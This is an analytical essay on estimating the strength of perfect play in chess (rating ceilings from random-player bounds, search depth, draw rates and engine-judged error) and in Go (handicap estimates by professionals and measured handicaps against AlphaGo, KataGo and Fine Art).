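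A ceiling of 4000 would mean that grandmasters rated 2800 draw only about one game in 500 against a perfect player, while a ceiling of 3500 would mean about one in 29. Where the ceiling falls in Regan's reasonable range therefore depends on how often an elite grandmaster could draw against an opponent who never errs and keeps setting problems. Results against today's engines give some idea of this, but few grandmasters play them in serious matches.

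### Counting a random player's chances

Regan's argument also works with a player who picks legal moves at random, whose minimum score against any opponent can be proved, but the resulting limit is enormous. Every position has at least one move that keeps the game-theoretic value, so this player has some chance of playing a whole game without a mistake. If chess is a draw with perfect play, such a game is at least a draw against any opponent. If one colour has a forced win, the random player gets that colour in half its games and wins those with the same small probability, so the guaranteed average score is the same.

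With b moves to choose from and n moves to make, the guaranteed score is at least ½ × (1/b)ⁿ. The corresponding gap is almost exactly

400 × (n × log₁₀ b + log₁₀ 2).

With 35 legal moves in each position and 40 moves in a game, the guaranteed score is about 9 × 10⁻⁶³ and the gap is at most about 24,800 points. Some versions of the calculation give 24,520, because they round the score to 5 × 10⁻⁶². A player who avoids ridiculous moves and chooses at random among three sensible ones does far better. Its guaranteed score is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which allows a gap of 7,754 points. (The version with the rounding slip has 7,720.)

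Both figures depend heavily on the length of the game. In the table, 40 moves is close to the average for human games, 64 is close to the average for games between computers, and 119 is the length of Edwards's draw with Osipov. The last column is for the case where two of the three sensible moves always keep the draw.

| Moves by each side | Any of 35 legal moves, one correct | Three sensible moves, one correct | Three sensible moves, two correct |
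|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24,826 | 7,754 | 2,938 |
| 64 | 39,649 | 12,335 | 4,628 |
| 119 | 73,618 | 22,831 | 8,502 |

Each further move adds 618 points to the gap for the random player and 191 for the player with three sensible moves. A true upper limit must therefore use the longest game the opponent can force, not an average length, because an opponent who wants to win will keep the game going as long as it can.

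Converting the gaps into ratings requires a rating for the weaker player. Guesses for the random player range from about −300 to 477, a small difference beside a gap of 24,800. For the player with three sensible moves, Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is a cautious choice, since he is certainly stronger than that player. Adding the gap of 7,754 gives an upper limit of 10,636, which rises to 15,217 with games of 64 moves.

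The limit for the sensible player also assumes that the three sensible moves always include one that keeps the draw, which can be false. In some positions the only saving move is a queen sacrifice that looks absurd, and a player who never considers it has no chance of a perfect game. The random player can pick any legal move, so its limit is safer, but at 25,000 it is too high to rule out any serious estimate of perfect play.

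## Extrapolating chess ratings to perfection

An upper limit on a perfect player's rating does not determine the rating itself, which several people have tried to estimate by extrapolation. They take a quantity that changes steadily as players get stronger, fit a line to it, and extend the line to the value a perfect player would have. The quantity can be the depth of an engine's search, the share of games that equal players draw, or the size of the mistakes an engine finds in players' moves. The resulting estimates range from 3193 to 6872.

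### Search depth

An engine that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. If each extra ply of search added the same number of rating points, simple addition would give the perfect player's rating.

In 2013 Diogo Ferreira measured what a ply is worth. He had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at fixed depths from 6 to 20 plies, and calculated rating differences from the scores. Measured against the depth-20 version, each ply was worth 66.3 points. Self-play gives only differences, so Ferreira also analysed the quality of play in the 2013 Candidates tournament, which let him put the depth-20 version at 2894 on the human scale. A game lasts about 80 plies, so a version that searched to the end would need 60 more:

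2894 + 60 × 66.3 = 6872.

The 80-ply game length is uncertain because it comes from human games, and using the 128 plies of a typical game between computers would give a rating of 10,054. An engine's stated depth also overstates how thoroughly it has searched, since it drops most moves after a brief look. The bigger problem is assuming that every ply adds 66.3 points, because Ferreira found diminishing returns within his own experiment. The table shows the ratings that result if each ply adds slightly less than the one before.

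| Fall in the gain with each ply | Rating at 80 plies | Rating at 128 plies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6872 | 10,054 |
| 2% | 5222 | 5835 |
| 5% | 4159 | 4215 |
| 10% | 3556 | 3557 |

Older measurements of the engine Komodo point towards the bottom row. In the forum thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a contributor found that going from 3 to 6 seconds a move on old hardware was worth 90 points, and going from 30 to 60 seconds was worth 70. He fitted the formula

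gain from a doubling = 100 × t^(−0.15),

where t is the time per move in seconds on a newer processor, about twice as fast. Each doubling is then worth about 10% less than the previous one. At a tournament pace of 180 seconds a move, the next doubling adds 46 points, and that doubling and all later ones, continued forever, add only about 465. If a further ply costs roughly a doubling of time, the bottom row applies. But the formula rests on a few measurements at short time controls, and nobody can test it over dozens of doublings.

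Kai Laskos, a regular on the same forum, also added up Komodo's shrinking gains. In the thread *Perfect play* he recalled a total of about 4450 on the scale of CCRL, the engine rating list. In *Doubling of time control* he estimated that Komodo would stop gaining from more time, and would draw every game against itself, at 3700 to 3800. He then withdrew some of his general claims about how ratings, draws and doublings are related. His two estimates are about 700 points apart, although both are for the same engine and allow for diminishing returns.

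Stockfish's developers have measured the same decline in another way. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a copy of their data, making the program 1% faster gains 2.10 points when each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. With six times as much time, the same speed-up gains 1.43 points, about a third less.

The most recent detailed figures come from a small AlphaZero-style engine, which learns by playing itself and uses a neural network to guide its search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained it for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He then played it against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Each match had 100 games, with the engine playing both colours from each of 50 openings.

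| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the previous row | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1658 | | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 | 41 |

The rating gain per doubling falls by more than two thirds over the table, though unevenly. Each rating has a margin of about 50 points, so the last two gains may not really differ. Braun also ran 4 lines of search at once at the third budget and 16 at the largest. This saves time, but each line starts without the results of the others, which may explain part of the decline. A ceiling extrapolated from four such ratings would be very unreliable. The ratings do rule out a constant gain per doubling, at least for this engine.

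The strongest engines may now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed. A contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) claims that a doubling used to be worth about 70 points and is now worth "almost 0". Another contributor disputes this, and neither posted a controlled test.

Part of this decline comes from the way ratings count draws. Suppose an engine with double time plays 100 games against its normal self and wins 10, loses 2 and draws 88. It scores 54%, a lead of 28 rating points. If the draws are left out, it scores 10 out of 12, a lead of 280 points. Adam Hair tested this with the engine Gaviota and reported in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that the gain per doubling shrinks much less when draws are left out. A post in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* claims that it doesn't shrink at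 all.

Headroom in chess is a gap in ordinary Elo points, which count draws, so the calculation should include them. But if extra thinking time adds almost no Elo, that may only mean that neither the faster nor the slower version of the engine makes mistakes large enough to lose. It does not show that the faster version has stopped improving or is close to perfect.

### Draw rates

If chess is a draw, two perfect players would draw every game, so one can estimate the rating of perfect play by plotting draw rate against rating and extending the trend to 100%. Rutman (2021), in *God's Chess Rating*, plotted humans and engines together, and his straight line reached 100% at a rating of 5237. He took the rising trend as evidence that chess is a draw, since in a game with a forced win the draw rate should fall to zero near perfect play.

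Rutman offered 5237 as a lower bound on a perfect player's rating because he expected the curve to flatten as it approached 100%. He added in the Lichess thread *is there a maximum theoretical elo* that engines were still too weak for the flattening to show.

Other people have fitted similar lines to other sets of games and got much lower estimates. A contributor to *Perfect play* used only CCRL engines facing opponents within 20 points of their own rating, and his line reached a 100% draw rate at 4400. A parabola fitted better, but Laskos preferred the line. He suspected that most of the engines above 3000 were mildly related, which would inflate their draw rate and bend the curve. Norm Pollock, who wrote the software used to filter the games, recommended removing games between versions of the same engine for the same reason. A contributor to *Chess is a Draw* had expected a maximum well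 over 4000 from old charts of this kind, but thought a newer test result pointed to about 3700.

These disagreements matter less than a problem with all of the lines, which is that the draw rate between equal players depends on how similar their mistakes are as well as how small they are. A contributor to the Chess.com thread *the rating of a perfect player* gives the example of two players 72 points apart, the stronger of whom scores 60%. For weak players, that might mean 55% wins, 35% losses and 10% draws. For engines, it might mean 25% wins, 5% losses and 70% draws. Players rated around 2700 draw many of their games with each other, but the best engines score close to 100% against them, so those draws can't mean that the players are close to perfect.

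A toy model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a player's mistakes in a game add up to 1.5 pawns on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the draw margin is one pawn. When two such players meet, their totals differ by more than a pawn in only about 2 games out of 100, so they draw the other 98 and look almost perfect. An opponent who makes no mistakes and keeps setting problems beats either of them whenever the player's total exceeds one pawn, which happens in about 95 games out of 100. This corresponds to a rating gap of about 640 points. The numbers are invented, and real mistakes do not simply add up, but the draw rate between the two players would not reveal the gap.

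The same model shows why the curve should not be straight. If the average totals stay equal, only the spread matters. A standard deviation of one pawn for each player produces draws in 52% of games, half a pawn in 84%, and a quarter of a pawn in 99.5%. The draw rate rises quickly at first, then barely changes as the players keep improving. A straight line through the first two values would reach 100% while mistakes were still large enough to lose games.

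Cosmo estimates that Stockfish 17, rated around 3650, already draws almost every game against itself from the normal starting position. Its draw rate is therefore close to 100% about 1600 points below 5237, the rating at which Rutman's line reaches 100%. This removes the reason for treating 5237 as a lower bound on the rating of perfect play, though that rating could still be above 3650.

A contributor to the Lichess thread proposed the better question of how strong a player must be to hold a draw against a complete tablebase that always plays the moves that are hardest to answer. Answering it would take games between very unequal players, and a line fitted to games between equals cannot replace them.

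### Mistakes as an engine counts them

Kenneth Regan, whose top-class argument put the limit in the 3800s, has also tried to rate players from their moves. Engines give each legal move a value, usually in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. If the best move leaves a player 0.48 of a pawn ahead and he plays one that leaves him 0.27 behind, the move loses 75 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss is the mean of these losses over many moves. Moves provide far more data than results, since a leading player might play only 100 games in a year but make about 3,000 moves worth analysing.

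The raw average is flawed because players lose more centipawns when one side is already ahead. *When Data Serves Turkey* (Regan, 2016) reports that players rated 2600 lose about 6 centipawns a move in even positions and 12 when they are three quarters of a pawn ahead. To correct for this, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) uses a scaled error, which gives each centipawn less weight as the advantage grows. At an advantage of x pawns the weight is 1/(1 + x), so losing half a pawn from an even position counts as ln 1.5, or 0.41, while slipping from two pawns ahead to one and a half counts as 0.18.

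A cruder measure is how often a player chooses the engine's first move. In the talk *Four Data Science Curveballs*, Regan distinguishes this from a version that also counts moves of equal value, which exist in 8–10% of positions.

Regan and Haworth gathered games between players of nearly equal rating and analysed them to a depth of 13 with Rybka 3, then a leading engine. They skipped the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table gives some of their results for 2006–2009.

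| Rating of both players | Agreement with Rybka's first choice | Average scaled error (pawns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 45.0% | 0.125 |

To turn moves into a rating, they modelled each player with two numbers, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with scaled error δ has probability

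p = p₀^(1/y), where y = exp(−(δ/s)^c).

The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, which fixes p₀. In a position with only two legal moves, one of them worse by 0.08, the values of s and c fitted to 2700-rated players (0.080 and 0.513) give the better move a probability of 67%. The values for 1900-rated players (0.153 and 0.457) give it 63%, and small differences like this, repeated over thousands of moves, separate a grandmaster from a club player.

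Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, applied the fitted model to a fixed set of positions from world championship events, so that every player faced the same test. He then fitted a line to the expected errors of players rated from 2200 to 2700:

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × error.

At zero error the rating is 3571, which Regan described as the rating of perfect play as judged by Rybka 3 at that depth. He found this reasonable because if a 2800-rated player can draw one game in 50 against an opponent, that opponent is rated at most 3600. The rule is sound, but nobody knew whether a 2800-rated player could draw that often against a perfect player. Regan's rougher rule for the engine Houdini 3, in *KWR's Screening Tests with Houdini 3*, starts from 3550.

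The line is fitted to errors from 0.088 down to 0.057, so it has to be extrapolated by almost twice that range to reach zero. A line through only the two strongest groups, 2600 and 2700, would reach zero error at 3800.

The formula can be checked against Rybka 3 at depth 13, which has zero error by this measure because its moves are compared with its own evaluations. Regan and Haworth put its strength at that depth between 2650 and 2700, based on an estimate by Larry Kaufman, who helped design it. The formula would give it a rating of 3571, about 900 points too high.

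Low error can also come from easy games. In the first nine games of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Regan's method rates their combined play at 2588. In games 10 to 29 it gives 3002, above any human rating before or since. The players cannot have improved by 400 points in a few weeks. Games 10 to 29 were much shorter, with about 41 analysed moves each compared with 65 in the first nine, and short, quiet games give players fewer chances to make mistakes. Using a fixed set of test positions evidently did not remove this effect.

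By 2016 Regan had nearly three million positions from 48,416 games, grouped at 36 rating levels, and two stronger engines, Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7. A straight line fitted to raw centipawn loss explained more than 99% of the variation and put perfect play at 3200 at most. But CCRL rated the two engines themselves higher than that, at 3337 and 3354. Scaling the errors made the fit slightly better and raised the estimate for perfect play to about 3400. Regan wrote that he could have stopped at the raw figures and claimed that a very large body of data put perfection at 3200. The close fit to the data did little to prevent a 200-point error in the extrapolation.

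His 2025 seminar notes at the University at Buffalo contain newer and more scattered figures:

- A linear fit of scaled error to games from July to December 2024 reaches zero at 3193.
- A quadratic fit to the January 2025 data reaches zero at about 3500. It was the only fit of scaled error to these ordinary tournament ratings that landed in the range of 3500 to 4000 that he considers reasonable.
- In Titled Tuesday, an online blitz event for titled players, the intercept is above 4600 on Chess.com's own rating scale. Regan subtracts about 600 points for the lower quality of fast games and at least 200 for the site's higher ratings, which leaves roughly 3800.
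- Complete agreement with the engine's first choice corresponds to a rating above 5000.

Stockfish 17 is already rated more than 400 points above 3193, so that figure cannot be a ceiling if it is on a scale close to the engines'. Extrapolating to 100% agreement with an engine gives too high a rating instead. Major engines choose the same move only about 75% of the time at the depths Regan uses, so there is no reason to expect a perfect player to match any of them on every move. Regan therefore uses the rating at 75% agreement, which falls within the range he considers reasonable. Similarly, a line through the top and bottom rows of the 2011 table reaches 75% agreement near 4000 and 100% near 5800. However, 75% is the rate at which imperfect engines agree with each other, and a perfect player might agree with them more or less often.

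Both measures depend on the strength of the engine used to judge play. Regan runs his analysis with limited time and depth, and he estimates the engine's rating under those limits at 3100 to 3200. He had not measured this formally, but it scored over 75% against a limited version of the engine Toga II, which Toga's programmer rated at about 2900. Error-based ratings also need values for many moves in each position, which takes more computation. In tests of Stockfish 15.1 at a fixed time control, listed in *Useful data*, reporting the two best moves instead of one lowered its rating by 97 points, and reporting five lowered it by 235.

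The method counts every disagreement between the player and the judge as the player's mistake. That is mostly right when the player is weaker than the judge, but when the player is stronger, many of the mistakes are the judge's. A player rated 3300 and a perfect player could both show a small error that has little to do with their own play. Regan warns that the data resolve differences in rating up to about 3100 and show only noise beyond that, so any higher estimate needs other evidence. The noise may start at lower ratings, since a chart in his talk *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* has a note about noise above 2575.

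A reader of *When Data Serves Turkey* suggested that the zero-error rating is just the engine's rating. The 2025 linear figure of 3193 would fit this, but the 2012 figure was about 900 points above the judging engine's strength. Regan replied that zero error means perfect play as judged by that engine, and that stronger engines and deeper searches had generally lowered the figure, which should have risen if it tracked the engine's rating.

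Better engines would not fully solve the problem, because a move that an engine rates lower is not always an error. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) points out that an engine may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result. Only a tablebase can show whether they do. In a drawn position, a perfect player that was indifferent between moves with the same result would lose centipawns on almost every move without ever making a mistake. Regan's formula could give it a lower rating than an ordinary grandmaster's.

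### The ceilings compared

The distances below are from Carlsen's 2804. For the figures from engine lists, they also assume that those lists match the FIDE scale.

| Method | Ceiling | Points above Carlsen | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth, constant gain | 6872 | 4068 | Every ply up to the 80th is worth 66 points |
| Search time, shrinking gains (Komodo) | about 4450 | about 1650 | The decline keeps its fitted shape far beyond the tests |
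| Draw rate, humans and engines | 5237 | 2433 | The draw rate rises in a straight line to 100% |
| Draw rate, engines only | about 4400 | about 1600 | Equal engines that always draw are perfect |
| Draws and time, Komodo against itself | 3700–3800 | 900–1000 | Nobody else could beat an engine that cannot beat itself |
| Scaled error, Rybka 3 (2012) | 3571 | 767 | An engine of about 2700 strength can recognise perfect moves |
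| Scaled error, linear fit (late 2024) | 3193 | 389 | The judging engine makes no mistakes |
| Scaled error, quadratic fit (January 2025) | about 3500 | about 700 | The curve keeps its shape beyond the strongest humans |
| Agreement with the engine's first choice | above 5000 | above 2200 | A perfect player always picks the engine's favourite move |

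## What Go professionals guessed before AlphaGo

Go players had a simpler way than chess players to talk about perfect play. They imagined a game against God, or the god of Go, and asked how many handicap stones a champion would need. Before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, most answers were between two and four.

### Who guessed what

Professionals generally agreed that a top player given a two-stone handicap would have a fair match against a perfect player, according to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*, the opening of a book by an amateur who followed the 2016 AlphaGo match from Seoul. Lee Sedol reportedly gave this answer, as did Go Seigen, the Chinese-born player who dominated Japanese Go in the mid-twentieth century. The chapter has no date or reference for either statement.

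One contributor to the forum thread *Human level far below the optimum* recalls an old anecdote in which a top professional claims, roughly, "I can play God on three stones." Another thinks the Japanese professional Hideo Otake "allegedly" said it. Both were writing after AlphaGo, many years after the remark was supposedly made.

The third account comes from Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005), a discussion on the Go wiki Sensei's Library, reproduces the passage. Wilcox writes that most estimates place God three ranks above top professionals, and that one professional reportedly said he wouldn't bet his life against God without a four-stone handicap. Myers's own two estimates are 4 and 4.5 stones.

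| Who | Date | Handicap | What it was for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go Seigen | Unknown | 2 stones | Even match | Retold by Go Magic without a source |
| Lee Sedol | Unknown | 2 stones | Even match | Retold by Go Magic without a source |
| Possibly Hideo Otake | Unknown | 3 stones | Unclear | Forum anecdote |
| "Most estimates" | 2005 or earlier | 3 ranks | Difference in strength | Wilcox's summary |
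| Unnamed professional | 2005 or earlier | At least 4 stones | Staking his life | Wilcox, reporting hearsay |
| BobMyers | December 2005 | 4, then 4.5 stones | Difference in strength | His own calculation |

Every statement by a professional in this table is hearsay. None is backed by an interview or article in Japanese, Korean or Chinese, the languages these players would normally have spoken. The table is decent evidence of what Go players commonly believed, but it doesn't reliably show what any particular champion said.

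### An even match and a safe one

Professionals guessed either how many stones would give the champion an even chance against perfect play, or how many would make losing nearly impossible, as he would want if his life were at stake. The second number has to be larger because a champion plays better on some days than on others.

The champion beats a perfect opponent if his total point loss is smaller than the lead his handicap provides. For a rough calculation, suppose that his total loss follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented figure). The leads below are KataGo's estimates, with komi at half a point.

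| Handicap | Black's lead | Chance of losing if he gives away 18 points on average | Chance of losing if he gives away 32 points on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 18.4 | about half | 96% |
| 3 stones | 32.1 | 4% | about half |
| 4 stones | 47.3 | about 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 36 |

If two stones make an even match, the champion is a strong favourite with three and almost safe with four. Go Seigen's two stones, the three in the anecdote and the four chosen by the man staking his life could then all describe the same gap. If three stones make an even match, the champion still has about one chance in 36 of losing with four, so a careful man staking his life would ask for more.

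The bell curve probably makes a four-stone handicap look safer than it is. A single misreading can kill a large group and cost 40 points at once, so large losses are more likely than a bell curve implies. The professional also set four stones as a minimum, and may not have felt safe even then.

Wilcox's "three ranks" is harder to compare with the other guesses, because it describes a difference in strength and therefore an even match. Its meaning also depends on which ranks he meant. Professionals have a separate scale from amateurs, and its lowest grade, 1 dan, is about as strong as a 7-dan amateur, according to the British Go Association's *Ratings, Grades and Handicaps*. Three amateur ranks equal three stones, while three professional ranks equal only about one. Wilcox probably meant amateur ranks, since his next sentence is about four stones.

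### What professionals had to go on

Professionals could compare their distance from the god of Go with the gaps between their own ranks. According to *Professional Go handicaps*, professional ranks were about 35 points apart on a scale where an amateur rank is 100 points, and the spacing has since shrunk to less than 30. At 35 points per rank, a 1 dan was about 2.8 stones weaker than a 9 dan, the highest rank. Under the old handicap system, a player took two stones against an opponent five ranks higher. So a 9 dan who guessed that he would need two stones against the god of Go was placing himself roughly as far below perfect play as a 4 dan was below him.

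This makes the guess more modest than it sounds to an amateur. Two or three stones covered most of the distance between the weakest professional and the strongest, and four exceeded it. But the professional ranks only measure the gaps between human players, not how much stronger than the top rank a player could be. Recent professionals also had little experience of taking stones from a stronger player, because they no longer give each other handicaps, as Bill Spight writes in the forum thread *The strength differences between professional levels is*.

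Professionals studying a finished game together, without a clock, find moves that the players missed. BobMyers tried to use this to estimate, in stones, how much stronger than the top rank a player could be. He assumed that the analysts find a clearly winning line for the loser in half of all lost games. A player who found those lines himself during the game would win 75% of his games against a previously equal opponent, up from 50%.

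His first version used the American Go Association's rating system, which he understood to give a player who is one stone stronger an 83% chance of winning. He therefore treated 75% as roughly one stone, which gave four stones if God is four times as far above the players as the analysts are. A day later he assumed that a one-stone difference gives 67% and a two-stone difference 83%, which makes 75% about a stone and a half. He multiplied that by three and got 4.5 stones.

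No evidence supports the multipliers of four and three, although Myers called the second "relatively uncontroversial". The starting point is also doubtful. Dave Sigaty, an amateur in Tokyo who had watched televised professional analysis for a year and a half, replied that analysts often find improvements, but don't find clear wins in half the lost games. When analysts find an improvement for the loser, they can also look for one for the winner a few moves earlier, and so on back to the start of the game.

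Sigaty later tried to count the wrong moves in an 1856 game between Honinbo Shuwa and his pupil Murase Yakichi. In the thread *Number of wrong moves* (2012), he went through a published commentary on the game, which drew on an older analysis by Go Seigen and Minoru Kitani, another leading player of the same generation. He counted only moves that a commentator clearly criticised, and found eleven. Judging by the move numbers, eight were Black's and three were White's. He considered two of Black's doubtful. Moves 13 to 84 were one long fight, in which the commentators found almost nothing to correct.

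Sigaty's count of eleven criticised moves in a whole game can make the masters look closer to perfect than they were. He deliberately left out remarks about changes in opening theory, since he wanted to judge the players by the standards of their time. The count also misses any mistake that every professional of the era made, or that the commentators would have made themselves. Myers's method has the same gap, because it measures how far play falls short of the best human analysis and then guesses how far that analysis is from perfect play.

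Professionals had the best reason for confidence about the end of the game, since fewer moves are left to calculate. Spight wrote in the 2012 thread that top players of the late nineteenth century almost never lost a point in the endgame. After time limits arrived in the early twentieth century, top players still rarely lost a point on moves that gained less than three points. Under today's short time limits, they lose points fairly late in the game. The gap therefore depends on how long the champion has to think, which none of the guesses specified. Another contributor, Robert Jasiek, asked for evidence of near-perfect endgames. He noted that correct endgame play can be hard to prove and that few theorists had checked real games.

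Many professionals also believed that little was left to find. The traditional name for 9 dan means "one who has entered the realm of gods", and according to Go Magic, most 9 dans thought they could compete with God if they had a handicap. After studying the games from AlphaGo's 2015 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, professionals rated it at about 5 dan and thought it would need a handicap of two stones or more against Lee. AlphaGo beat him without a handicap in March 2016. It had months to improve between the two matches, so their rating may have been more accurate than their forecast.

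### Counting errors from the win rate

In an undated message to the computer-go mailing list, a contributor who signed as Brian used Black's win rate to estimate how often "top" professionals, by which he meant title holders, make mistakes. This approach requires no expert opinion about individual moves.

1. One colour should have a forced win with komi at 6.5 points, and Brian supposed that it was Black. A perfect player would then always win with Black.
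2. When title holders play each other, Black wins only about 53% of the games.
3. A player who makes about 130 moves and errs on 1% of them gets through a whole game without an error 27% of the time, since 0.99^130 = 0.27. Black can also win after an error if White's errors balance it. If both players err on 1% of their moves, Black wins about 63%, which is too many.
4. An error rate of 2% still gives Black too many wins. Brian thought that about 9% would bring the figure down to 53%, which means about a dozen errors per player per game.
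5. At 2 points an error, a dozen errors lose 24 points. At 6 points a stone, that is four stones.

The last step uses the wrong value for a stone. Six points is roughly the advantage of moving first, which is half the value of an extra move. This confusion was common. In Myers's discussion, one contributor counted playing Black without komi as half a stone and later wondered whether it was worth a full stone.

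By KataGo's estimates, a champion who gave away 24 points a game would need a handicap of between two and three stones, or about 2.4 by linear interpolation. This correction brings Brian's calculation close to Go Seigen's supposed answer.

The agreement is worth little, because the dozen errors do not follow from the 53%. Brian gave no formula, but his 63% can be reproduced by assuming that every error costs the same and that Black wins whenever he makes no more errors than White. Between equal players, Black then wins half of the games in which the numbers of errors differ and all of those in which they match:

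Black's win rate = ½ + ½ × (chance that both make the same number of errors).

| Errors per 100 moves | Errors per player per game | Chance of equal numbers | Black's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 26% | 63% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 18% | 59% |
| 9 | 11.7 | 9% | 54% |
| 22 | 28 | 6% | 53% |

On these assumptions, a win rate of 55% implies eight or nine errors by each player, 54% implies Brian's dozen, and 53% implies about 28. No error rate produces 52%. The estimate more than triples between 55% and 53%. At 2 points each, 28 errors would lose the champion 56 points a game, and the champion would need a handicap of four to five stones. Title holders don't play each other often enough to measure the win rate to within one percentage point, which takes about 10,000 games.

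The assumption that all errors lose the same number of points matters even more. *Strength as error distribution*, a 2019 forum thread, more realistically describes a player's errors as many small ones and a few large ones. It proposes describing strength with two numbers, the average total loss per game and how much that total varies. Black's win rate between equal players depends on the variation. If both players gave away exactly 20 points in every game, Black would always win, and the same would be true if both gave away 60.

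Suppose that each error loses either 1 point or 3 with equal probability, keeping the average at 2, and that perfect play leaves Black half a point ahead. A win rate of 53% then requires only four or five errors from each player, for a loss of about 9 points each, half the value of a two-stone handicap. The same win rate and average error are therefore consistent with a loss of either 9 points or 56.

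The 2-point average is also a guess, and people disagree about such values even when judging a specific position. In the thread *How many points do mistakes lose?*, three players judged the same opening position. One called it about even, another put the lead at about 3 points, and the third put it at more than 6. Spight notes that professionals also give up points on purpose, often choosing an inferior endgame move that does not lose them the game. A score-maximising opponent would count those points as losses.

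Brian's argument depends on whether Black or White has the forced win, although he wrote that it doesn't. If White had it, White would win the games in which the errors balance, and Black's win rate would be below 50% at any error rate. KataGo's estimates lean towards White by a fifth of a point at 6.5 komi, which is too little to settle who has the win. If White does have it, Black's 53% win rate must have some other cause, such as professionals of the time handling the black side better, and can't be used to estimate how many mistakes they made.

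## What handicap games against programs have shown since AlphaGo

Before AlphaGo, no opponent was strong enough to give a champion stones, so nobody could test the guesses that a champion would need two to four stones against perfect play. Programs can now give stones to anyone, so handicap games can measure how far a champion is from a program, though that is only part of the distance to optimal play.

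### Stones measured between programs

The first new figures came from games in which programs played each other. In May 2017, David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, presented DeepMind's measurements in Wuzhen, China. AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015, could give four stones to the best earlier programs, which played at about amateur 6 dan. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, could give AlphaGo Fan three stones. AlphaGo Master, which had just gone 60 games unbeaten against top professionals, was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Silver added that handicaps measured between programs do not necessarily hold against humans, according to *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017).

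Adding the steps together shows why he was careful. Master would be ten stones above an amateur 6 dan, while the rank comparisons given earlier put the best humans only about four stones above one. AlphaGo Fan would then have equalled a 9 dan, AlphaGo Lee would have been three stones stronger than a 9 dan, and Master six. But professionals who studied AlphaGo Fan's games put it at about 5 dan, and AlphaGo Lee lost an even game to Lee Sedol. The sum is rough because dan ranks vary from place to place, but it is too high at both points where it can be checked against human results.

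Professionals at the summit suggested that the reason was AlphaGo's slack play when it was ahead. It had just let Ke Jie, then China's leading player, finish within half a point. A version that starts with three stones is far ahead from the first move, so it may give back points until the stronger version catches up. A second account of the talk, in the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, gives the same explanation. A contributor to *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?* suggested that a new version might instead have learned to exploit one particular weakness of the old one, such as the one Lee had found in his winning game. That would produce a big handicap between the two programs without showing much about how either would do against people.

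A home experiment from 2020 shows how large the first effect can be. In *KataGo : How many stones ?*, Vargo tested how many stones KataGo could give a professional, using a weakened KataGo as a stand-in. Limited to 35 playouts (simulated continuations) per move, the weakened version scored about 48% against a version of Leela Zero, another program, that Vargo took to be of professional strength. The full KataGo then gave the weakened version handicaps of three and five stones.

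While Vargo was testing, KataGo's author, David Wu, changed how the program plays when it receives stones. The new version treats an opponent who gives stones as the stronger player and plays more conservatively. Vargo repeated the tests with the same neural network on both sides.

| Stones | Stronger side's search per move | Stronger side's record, old Black | Stronger side's record, cautious Black |
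|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 visits | 24 wins, 11 losses | 7 wins, 28 losses |
| 5 | 8,000 visits | 6 wins, 4 losses | 0 wins, 10 losses |
| 3 | 8,000 visits | not played | 4 wins, 6 losses |

KataGo seemed able to give a professional five stones in tests with the old Black, but could not quite manage three with the cautious one. Ten games are few, but a change from 6–4 to 0–10 is hard to attribute to luck. Wu had warned that the first tests probably overestimated the handicap, because professionals who receive stones are also likely to play safe, and he thought the new tests might still overestimate it.

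### Fine Art's games with professionals

*FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps against 9d players* (event_horizon, 2017) lists the accounts that Tencent's program Fine Art used on the Fox server, where it gave two to four stones to players with the site's 9-dan rank. Fine Art won 68 games and lost 22 on one account, and won 19 and lost 12 on another. Only a few of the opponents at two or three stones were professionals, and most of those were inactive or had low ratings.

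The program then improved and faced stronger opponents. On 17 January 2018 it gave Ke Jie two stones and beat him in 77 moves, about a third of the length of an ordinary game. Ke admitted that Fine Art was his equal when giving him two stones, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. (The announcement gives no year, but the Chess Programming Wiki dates it to 19 January 2018.) Since an upgrade on 10 January, Fine Art had won 30 of its 34 games against professionals, all at two stones.

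Those 30 wins are better evidence than Ke's single game. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for the god of Go, that a professional's net loss of points follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. To win only 4 of 34 games from an 18-point lead, these professionals would have to lose about 28 points a game on average, which is worth 2.7 stones. With a standard deviation of 15, the average loss would be worth about 3.3 stones.

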